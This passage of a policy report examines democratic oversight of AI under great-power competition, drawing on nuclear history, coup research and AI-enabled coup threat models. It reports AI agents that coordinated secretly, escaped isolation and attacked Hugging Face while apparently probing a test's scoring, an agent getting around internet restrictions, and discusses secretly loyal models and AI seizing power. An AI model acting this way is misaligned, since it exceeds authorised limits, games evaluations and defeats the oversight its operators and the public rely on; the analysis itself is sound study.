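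The Atomic Energy Act gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control over the materials, the factories and the bombs. It also created a joint committee of Congress, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". So a democracy took back a good deal of control from a secret wartime project, but it had time to do so. Congress debated for ten months while no other country had the bomb. In AI, the average American lead over China is shorter than ten months.

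The new law strengthened civilian control more than it strengthened democratic checks. It made almost all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission decided otherwise. In April 1947, a commission memo told staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Those reasons had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. The memo became public only in the 1990s.

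The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew the secrets, but it also became one of the bomb's keenest supporters. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem, because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress split those two jobs between different agencies in 1974.

### One person's decision

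On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody should drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. In 1948 the military asked to take custody of the weapons and he refused, reportedly because he didn't want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to use one.

This was full civilian control, but only the president had a formal say. Congress has never required the president to get anyone else's agreement before ordering a nuclear attack. Missiles that could cross the world in 30 minutes made such a requirement harder to add. They also weakened civilian control. By the end of the 1950s, President Eisenhower had secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

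Competition also shortened the debate about what to build. In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and a small group of officials debated it in secret for three months. Truman's final meeting with his advisers lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he said the United States had no choice.

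### Emergencies and agreement

Presidents often act first in an emergency and leave the other branches to object afterwards. Those objections can succeed, even in wartime. During the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the troops needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he gave the mills back.

A race is much more likely to weaken oversight if everyone agrees with it. *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2024) argues that overwhelming agreement between the parties, both houses of Congress and the president should sometimes cause alarm. Constitutional checks work because somebody wants to use them. When nobody does, groupthink becomes more likely, and officials inside the government check each other less.

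One of their examples is the internment of Japanese Americans. President Roosevelt authorised it by executive order in February 1942, and Congress, with almost no opposition, soon passed a law to enforce it. The government confined about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944 after government lawyers failed to tell it that a naval intelligence report had found most Japanese Americans loyal. Another example is the Vietnam War. In August 1964 Congress took two days to give President Johnson broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia, partly because of a reported North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never took place. Only two senators and no House members voted against the resolution.

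Deeks and Eichensehr count today's tensions with China among the newer cases of broad political agreement. Members of Congress disagree about chip exports and AI regulation, but few argue that the United States should be content to come second. Anyone who wants to question a programme that promises to beat China therefore starts at a large disadvantage.

### Why the garrison state didn't arrive

In "The Garrison State" (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell described where permanent military competition might lead. Aircraft had put whole populations in danger, and he thought rulers could use that danger to demand obedience. Power would pass from businessmen and politicians to "specialists on violence", soldiers who had also learned to manage factories and public opinion. Legislatures would survive mainly as ceremony. Lasswell offered this as a possibility to watch for.

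The Cold War was a fairly good test of his idea, and the United States mostly avoided becoming a garrison state. Defence spending peaked at about 14% of the economy in 1953 and had fallen below 5% by the late 1970s. Congress never put Truman's plan for universal military training into effect, and the draft ended in 1973. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg credits Americans' distrust of a strong central government and institutions that gave opponents many chances to block one. He argues that these limits also helped the country win, because the American economy stayed healthy while the Soviet Union exhausted itself.

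Friedberg's evidence is strongest on how much the government took from society in taxes, conscripts and control of industry. Lasswell also asked who would make the decisions, and the United States has a worse record on that question. Although it refused universal military training, it let the president alone decide whether to start a nuclear war.

An AI race might also provoke less of the resistance that Friedberg describes. People have much less reason to notice a classified test of an AI model than a tax rise or a draft notice, and private investors pay for most of the data centres. Some Americans do resist when the race affects them directly, but their local campaigns against data centres are mostly about land, water and electricity.

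The United States avoided a garrison state partly by buying its weapons from private companies instead of making them in government factories. That kept the government smaller, but it helped create the "military-industrial complex" whose influence Eisenhower warned about in his 1961 farewell address. He also warned that a scientific and technological elite might capture public policy.

AI could deepen this dependence. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that American military power increasingly relies on systems that private companies own. They think these companies are helping to create the race as well as joining it, and have commercial reasons to do so. OpenAI, for instance, told the US government that the race was effectively over if American companies couldn't train on copyrighted material while Chinese ones could. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four Silicon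 Valley executives as lieutenant colonels. A regulator that wants to be strict with such companies has to consider that the armed forces may soon need them, and often has to ask the same companies how their models work.

### Does oversight cost security?

"A Boom with Review" (2012), by the political scientist Michael Colaresi, compared democracies and found that those with stronger oversight of national security, such as powerful legislative committees and freedom-of-information laws, tended to do better in international disputes. This is evidence against the assumption, common among people who want less oversight during a race, that oversight makes a country weaker.

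Colaresi's explanation in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) is that a government may need to keep a secret while it is useful, but investigators can review the decision later, once the secret has lost most of its value to an enemy. Leaders who expect this review have a reason to behave well, and citizens who know about it have a reason to support policies they can't yet see. Colaresi's evidence is a correlation across a fairly small number of democracies, and countries with good oversight may also be well governed in other ways that could explain it. The correlation is still evidence against the idea that oversight is simply a handicap.

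A decisive AI advantage would be a hard case for his argument, because reviewing a decision later works only if somebody can still punish the people who made it. Suppose a leader would gain B by misusing a secret programme and lose L if overseers exposed and punished the misuse. Let q be the chance that the facts come out after T years, and s the chance that overseers who have the power to punish the leader in one year still have it the next. Review deters the leader if

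q × s^T × L > B.

If the penalty is ten times the gain, q is 50% and s is 90%, review works as long as it happens within about 15 years. The United States normally declassifies old records after 25 years, which would be too late. If the pursuit of an advantage lowered s to 60%, review would have to happen within about three years. Nobody knows the real values, but the faster power shifts towards the people who hold the secrets, the sooner outside review has to happen.

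### The double black box

AI adds a second difficulty, which Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. The outer box is the ordinary secrecy of national security agencies. The inner box is an AI system whose workings even its makers don't fully understand. In an essay for Just Security, *The Double Black Box*, Deeks lists the people who normally check secret policy on the public's behalf, including members of Congress, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She worries that even those with access to the agencies' secrets won't understand the AI system.

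*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes how AI could weaken oversight. A government lawyer who has to decide whether an operation is legal may be unable to trace the data behind the system that recommended it, especially if a contractor trained the system. Members of Congress may not know why a weapon failed, how much it was acting on its own, or whether an intelligence agency used AI to write a report they are relying on. As a result, they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks adds that Congress may also have little desire to investigate, because both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

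Speed weakens oversight further. Deeks gives the example of autonomous cyber operations, which could start an armed conflict through a hostile act that nobody intended. Congress would learn about it only after the fighting had begun. She proposes that agencies notify Congress of certain AI decisions, much as presidents must report sending troops into hostilities. Patel sees a practical problem with this, because a troop deployment is a single event, while a system that helps to run a battlefield may make judgements continuously. Congress would first have to decide which judgements agencies must report.

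The opacity of an AI model (the inner box) may be easier to overcome than the government secrecy around it (the outer box). If the agency allowed it, an inspector general could rerun a model's decision a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which is impossible with a colonel's decision. The obstacle is mostly ordinary secrecy, which governments can relax when they have to. Patel points out that Congress has required the government to review important rulings of the secret foreign intelligence court for release. As a result, the public has learned a fair amount about surveillance programmes, even from redacted documents.

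### The unpublished framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of 2 June, told agencies to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on this process does not authorise compulsory licensing. It cites no emergency law and requires no report to Congress.

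Secrecy about the tests makes sense, because a published test would show foreign hackers what the government is worried about. Secrecy is harder to justify for the voluntary framework, which explains how companies and the government should deal with each other. The order doesn't classify the framework, but in August the White House decided to keep it private too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the companies taking part would see the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

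Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials showed companies the final AI framework at a meeting in early August but didn't let anyone photograph it, so the people who were supposed to follow it had to rely on memory. The framework contained no process for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for government review because they knew too little about it. In that case, the secrecy would have left the government, as well as everyone else, knowing less about the technology.

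### Pledges under competition

Without binding federal rules, much depends on what companies promise, and several promises have not lasted. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on weapons. In February 2025, Google removed its commitments not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It cited global competition for AI leadership as one reason.

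Anthropic's change was more directly about the race. In 2023 it had promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that nobody is safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But leads between companies are short, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may hardly ever apply.

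Companies did pause later that year, though. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It then shelved the release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

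These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are good evidence that companies can show restraint while competing. Anthropic paused some work only months after giving up its promise to pause, so a company's written policy doesn't perfectly predict what it will do. However, most of the pauses followed alarming incidents, and the companies decided for themselves how long to pause. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that it was on hold.

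### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review their compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

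Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

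The Force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It must both keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. The Atomic Energy Commission struggled with a similar pair of duties for nearly 30 years. Andrew Ferguson's position is particularly awkward because the Federal Trade Commission, which he chairs, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, while the Force he helps lead is supposed to make sure that American AI wins.

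Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the clock. The Force asked the president's science advisers to study AI's risks, but didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Its recommendations are due in February 2027. Four months is quick for a government, but if AI models keep overtaking each other as often as they have since early 2024, the lead will change two or three times before then.

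The Force has gone furthest on incident reporting. A government that relies on companies to report their own accidents learns about them when the companies choose to disclose them. OpenAI, for example, delayed telling Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Axios found that by September Congress had passed no law on reporting AI incidents, although some American states and the European Union had their own rules. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, will build an early-warning system for the Force, and that the Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate delays.

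MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes how Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August. Clayton cited this as a reason to consider mandatory reporting by companies. Such reports would be a real check on companies, but they would do less to inform Congress or the public if they went only to the Pentagon and the White House.

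Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December and will aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, as publicly traded companies do, but since 2002 American law has put public companies' auditors under a board that can inspect and punish them. The accord has no comparable legal enforcement. Its controls are meant to stop AI models from doing things their makers didn't intend, so they don't cover a president's deliberate use of AI. The companies can limit that use mainly by refusing to sell certain things, which is what the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about.

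### Who is still pushing back

Congress still has some oversight of AI companies. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November voters gave the Democrats control of Congress, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will investigate AI companies' conduct over the past two years. Congress could not have investigated the Manhattan Project this way in 1944, when only seven of its members had been told about it.

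People inside the AI industry are also raising concerns. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both said AI development needs pacing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. The following month, New York's city council heard from AI company representatives and from people who had recently left the companies (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

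The atomic scientists had much the same effect in 1945, but only once the war was over. In July, before it ended, about 70 of them signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless Japan had refused public terms of surrender. The petition went through official channels, and he never saw it. Today's AI researchers can resign and talk to reporters about their work because most of them work for private companies on unclassified projects. If the government took over the leading projects to win the race, as Aschenbrenner and others have expected, researchers could go to prison for talking to reporters in the same way.

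## Would automated forces answer to elected civilians?

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, but that he had not done so. The 190 lawmakers who had got into the building voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

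Legislatures, courts and reporters mostly act before or after a government uses force. While force is being used, a lot depends on the people who receive the orders. If machines replaced those people, a president like Yoon might have his orders carried out. But soldiers have also overthrown many elected governments, which an army of obedient machines might never do.

### The guardianship dilemma

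An army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to take it over. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Samuel Huntington made the first attempt at a systematic theory of the problem in a 1957 book, according to No Left Turns' *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (2007).

Huntington wanted to keep the military obedient through professionalism. He argued that civilians should set policy and leave officers a good deal of freedom in purely military matters, and that officers who take pride in their expertise would then stay out of politics. He called this "objective control". Under "subjective control", one civilian group keeps the army obedient by making it share that group's interests and outlook. An AI force trained to put one president's wishes first would be an extreme case of subjective control, because it would protect that president rather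 than civilian government in general.

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Duke political scientist Peter Feaver compared the armed forces to employees who "work" or "shirk" depending on how closely their employer watches them and how likely it is to punish them. Shirking can mean stalling as well as openly disobeying. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that American officers became more political during the Cold War and that civilians regularly intruded into military matters. The United States prevailed in the Cold War without much of the objective control that Huntington had thought it would need.

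Machines can record every order they receive, which should make them easier to monitor than soldiers, but civilians may find it harder to oversee the people who run them. In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, the political scientist Risa Brooks expects AI to widen the gap between what officers and civilians know, which could help officers steer politicians towards the policy the officers prefer.

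*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a serious foreign threat can make a coup less likely. A general who seizes power also takes over the job of defeating the enemy, and he may not want that job if the enemy is strong. Most writers on the guardianship dilemma assume that foreign threats make a coup more likely, because they force a government to build up its army.

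A simplified version of their model shows when he would. Let k be the general's chance of a successful coup and e his chance of beating the foreign enemy. Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, serving the present ruler is worth b, and defeat is worth nothing. Attempting a coup costs him c. Loyalty is then worth be on average and a coup is worth ke − c, so he stays loyal if

e(k − b) ≤ c.

Suppose k is 80%, b is 0.5 and c is 0.2. If he has a 90% chance of beating the enemy, loyalty is worth 0.45 and a coup is worth 0.52, so he rebels. If he has a 50% chance, loyalty is worth 0.25 and a coup is worth 0.20, so he stays loyal. He rebels only if his chance of beating the enemy is above two in three.

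Some evidence outside the model supports this. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely when a country was at war or in a crisis. In their account, the danger arises when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy gives the army more resources than it needs, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, can safely turn on her.

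If a country's decisive strategic advantage meant that no rival could defeat it, e would be close to 1 in the model. Whoever ran the country's forces would no longer need to worry about the enemy and, with the numbers above, would rebel. Even before the country gained that advantage, politicians and generals might disagree about how dangerous a rival's AI was, because AI is hard to count.

### Why soldiers join coups

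In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh concluded that coups are less like battles or elections than like coordination games, which he defines as situations in which everyone has an incentive to do what the others are doing (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

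Most officers in a coup want to avoid a civil war and being on the losing side. Suppose a colonel dislikes the plotters but cares more about not backing the loser than about politics. If losing would be equally bad for him on either side, it makes sense for him to join the coup whenever he thinks it is more likely than not to succeed. If his colleagues reason the same way, a coup can succeed even if hardly anyone wants it, or fail even if it is popular.

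Plotters therefore try to seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says a broadcast works because every officer knows the others have heard it too. A tweet spreads too slowly, and nobody can tell who has seen it.

Governments can also appeal directly to soldiers to disobey rebel commanders. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on television and radio to forbid soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate with the rebels, and the revolt collapsed within days.

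Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, thinks Singh's theory is broadly right but leaves out too much. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data start in 1950. In the failed Japanese coup of February 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put them down, and almost nobody would defy a man they considered divine. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the country through a mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In both cases, officers' expectations of each other still mattered, but those expectations depended on what people thought was right and on what civilians did.

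This guesswork wouldn't affect a force of machines that all answered to one person. Their leader wouldn't need a television station to gain their support, and a speech like de Gaulle's wouldn't make them switch sides. A machine force that answered to the law would be just as hard for plotters to bluff. Singh says coups usually aren't like battles, but with either kind of force they would become more like them.

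### Why soldiers refuse to fire

Security forces' refusal to follow orders matters most when a government faces huge crowds. Stephan and Chenoweth compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, versus 26% of violent ones. In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth names loyalty shifts among security forces as one of four keys to success. The advantage of nonviolent campaigns may be shrinking, since Chenoweth and Shay report in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that their success rate has fallen since 2001.

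Soldiers who face peaceful crowds don't usually change sides. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support. Desertion and side-switching were more likely during violent campaigns. The South Korean soldiers who moved slowly responded in a fairly typical way.

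*Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) examines ten cases from this century in which a leader facing mass protests called on the army for help. Armies refused in Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt, and all seven leaders lost power. Armies obeyed in Bolivia in 2003, Iran in 2009 and Bahrain in 2011. Their obedience kept the rulers of Iran and Bahrain in power, but Bolivia's president resigned anyway after his troops killed dozens of people.

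These are extreme cases, because a leader who can handle protests with police never has to ask the army. One officer's refusal may also not be enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the 38th Army took part in the massacre.

Pion-Berlin and his co-authors found that armies were more likely to stay in their barracks if they felt badly paid or equipped, identified with the public more than with the government, or thought policing crowds was beneath them. They were also more likely to refuse if the order was illegal or if they were divided among themselves. Defence-in-Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) adds that soldiers, especially conscripts, can falter when they have to shoot at their compatriots and doubt that their side will win.

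Most of these reasons wouldn't apply to a machine, which has no salary and no relatives in the crowd. Engineers could train it to refuse illegal orders, but that may be the only one of these motives they could deliberately reproduce. Its refusals would depend largely on what its designers had decided to teach it, whereas a soldier can refuse for reasons that nobody approved in advance.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

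Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as military planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI exists yet, but in April 2025 many researchers and company leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers.

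The first is singular loyalty, in which AI workers or soldiers openly put one leader's orders first. A president could ask for this without planning a coup. As commander-in-chief, he could say that the armed forces have to obey him, which is usually true. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers because war looks likely. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

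Singular loyalty could also develop gradually without robot infantry. Brooks imagines the commander of a group of warships telling an AI system to "protect the carrier", bypassing the junior commanders who coordinate the defence today. Each of those junior commanders can now question an unlawful order, or at least ask for it in writing.

The second danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the army or the government but actually serves someone else. The person most likely to arrange this is an executive of a leading AI company, especially once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors and few people are watching. In 2025, secretly building such a loyalty into a major model would have been very difficult, and Forethought describes the deception that developers could then train into models as basic and easy to discover. Better AI would help people both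 create and detect hidden loyalties, so the danger is greatest if the company being inspected has much better AI than the inspectors.

The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. They could use it even if the armed forces had no robots. This is harder when AI companies have only short leads over one another, as they do now, but a chief executive could demand access to an unreleased model that most employees weren't allowed to use.

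These dangers could reinforce each other. An executive whose AI workers were openly loyal could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it which officers to promote and which legal arguments would work. The singular case seems the most important to understand in detail, because it needs the least deception and could arise from a procurement decision that looked proper.

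### How many soldiers would a leader still need?

Suppose a leader needs half of a country's coercive force to take control, and a share a of that force is automated and loyal to the leader. If h is the share of the human forces that must also join, then

a + h(1 − a) = 0.5,

which gives

h = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a).

With no automation, the leader needs half of the soldiers. That share falls to about 29% when 30% of the force is automated, and to zero when half is. The decline gets steeper as automation spreads. Automating the first 10% of the force lowers the required share of soldiers by less than six percentage points, while going from 40% to 50% automation lowers it by almost 17.

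The same machines would make a coup harder if they took no part in it. The leader would then have to draw half of the total force from the human forces alone, so h would be 0.5 / (1 − a).

| Automated share of all force | Human forces needed if the machines obey the leader | Human forces needed if the machines refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 56% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 40% | 17% | 83% |
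| 50% | 0% | 100% |

An army that is 30% automated could therefore be much more dangerous or much safer than today's, depending on whose orders take priority. Dividing control of the machines also makes a coup harder. If the automated 30% consists of three equal parts under separate authorities, and only one part obeys the leader while the others do nothing, the leader needs 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, of the soldiers. That is more than if there were no machines. This is why Forethought wants no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

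Half is an arbitrary threshold. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept everyone else from intervening. If 10% of the force were enough, a leader would need no human soldiers once 10% was automated and loyal. The threshold could also be higher than half, because holding a country takes more people than seizing its capital, and a hostile population can make it very difficult to govern.

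The calculation also assumes that the remaining soldiers decide independently. If Singh is right, they will try to guess who is going to win, and a leader who already controls 30% of the force will seem likely to. Each soldier who joins would make the leader's victory seem more likely to the rest. The share of soldiers the leader has to persuade could therefore be well below 29%.

### Could obedient machines protect democracy?

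Armies have been a serious danger to elected governments. McMahon and Slantchev count 260 coups between 1919 and 2004. In September 1973 Chile's officers overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected president, and one of them, Augusto Pinochet, ruled for more than 16 years. If Chile's tanks and planes had worked only on the president's orders, Pinochet couldn't have used them.

Obedient machines would also end quieter kinds of resistance. Brooks recalls that in the 1950s General Matthew Ridgway campaigned against President Eisenhower's plan to rely mainly on nuclear weapons because he feared it would leave the army with too little to do. Machines wouldn't defend their own branch of the service, exaggerate the cost of a policy to block it, or wait for the next election in the hope of a better president. Elected leaders would find it easier to keep their promises to voters.

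This benefit is greatest in countries where coups are common, but those countries are mostly not the ones building the most advanced AI. The United States has never had a successful military coup. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing these soldiers with machines that obeyed the president would guard against a fairly small danger while removing one of the main obstacles to a president staying in office after losing an election.

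Civilian control is only part of democratic control. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes how the public delegates authority to the government, which then delegates the use of force to the military. Obedient machines would strengthen the government's control over the military, but they would not make the government obey the public. They could even weaken the public's control, because a government that no longer needed its soldiers' consent would have less reason to worry about how their families voted.

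Deciding what a well-designed machine should refuse is also hard. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) returns to the problem of keeping armed forces strong enough to protect society and obedient enough not to threaten it. He has long argued that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong", meaning that officers should carry out lawful policies even if they think them foolish. A machine that refused every order it assessed as mistaken would become an unelected guardian, but one that never refused would serve anyone who got hold of the presidency.

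So the machine would have to tell a foolish order from an unlawful one, sometimes before any court could. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's conduct. Some orders are easier to judge. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, and an engineer could train a machine never to keep lawmakers out of the Assembly building. But a president could describe the lawmakers as terrorists or claim the vote was forged, and the machine might have no way to check.

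### Would the machines obey?

An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that an AI force would do what its leader wanted, which this report has assumed so far. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack without being asked to, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

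This should alarm a would-be dictator. The agents pursued their task by means that their owner hadn't approved and didn't notice in time. They also coordinated with each other, so the trouble spread far beyond a single faulty program. In a coup, systems like these might attack the wrong building or cooperate for purposes of their own. Forethought considers a scenario in which a coup succeeds at first, and the AI systems that carried it out later take power from the person who ordered it.

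The incident is much less reassuring for anyone who hopes machines will protect the constitution. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd holds back because he thinks the order is wrong, whereas these agents went beyond their orders and broke into another company's systems. About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, but that doesn't mean they objected to it. An automated army that disobeyed in this way would be unreliable and no more likely to act within the law.

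Suppose half of all force is automated and programmed to obey a leader, but only 80% of the machines work as intended. The leader then controls 40% of all force instead of 50%, and needs a fifth of the soldiers to make up the difference. That would give soldiers back some of their power to stop a coup. But machines that run the same software are likely to fail together, so the leader might instead face an 80% chance that every machine works and a 20% chance that none do. Someone desperate enough to attempt a coup might accept those odds.

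Companies will also try to fix the problem, and armed forces have strong reasons to reject weapons that ignore orders. But methods that make an AI system reliably do what its operator wants would make it more useful to any general, honest or not. Such safety research lowers the risk of another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but it could raise the risk of a coup if it deals only with obedience.

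### How automated are armed forces today?

In the calculation above, *a* is the share of force that a leader could use without help from anyone who might refuse, not the share of weapons that contain some AI. Today *a* is close to zero in every country.

Some weapons already choose and fire at targets by themselves. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision, but the ship's crew still has to load it, repair it and switch it on. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, and most of them still have human pilots. Uncrewed aircraft also need a lot of people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours.

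The Predator illustrates Jon Lindsay's more general argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that people worry too much about AI replacing soldiers and too little about the new work it creates for them. Cars replaced horses, but they also needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations. AI has done best in business, where data are plentiful and the rules are fairly stable. War offers much less of either, because it is rare and the enemy is trying to confuse you.

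Lindsay cites a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas thought that nobody could write software on that scale that would work the first time it was used in a real attack, because there would be no realistic way to test it. In Vietnam and on navy ships, programmers had made military software reliable by fixing it in the field. A coup carried out by machines would have the same weakness, because its leader couldn't rehearse it and would need willing programmers to fix anything that went wrong.

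This is a good reason to doubt that robots will soon replace whole armies, although Lindsay was writing before AI agents could work alone for hours on difficult tasks. It is less reassuring about repression at home, because AI might be able to control a crowd well before it could win a war. Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI mostly in settings with strong institutions and orderly data. A modern capital city is such a setting, since its government has maps, cameras, phone records and identity databases. Unarmed protesters are also less able than a foreign army to jam drones.

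Competition pushes armed forces towards more automation. Hill and Gerras (2024), both professors at the US Army War College, think future battles will move too fast for a person to be realistically involved in every decision. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall was talking about speed in combat, and his argument doesn't justify taking people out of decisions about using troops at home. But an army could use the same drones in both settings, and if it had replaced its human pilots to prepare for a war with China, it wouldn't have them when a president sent the drones to a protest.

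### Why autocrats want robot soldiers more

Dictators have much more reason than elected leaders to fear their own armies. McMahon and Slantchev cite research showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. An army can also bring down a dictator by refusing to put down an uprising. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, which often survive a change of regime and so have little motive to save the ruler.

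Russia came close to both dangers in June 2023. The mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. His men shot down several aircraft. Most of the regular army did little to stop them, and the mutiny ended only when Prigozhin made a deal.

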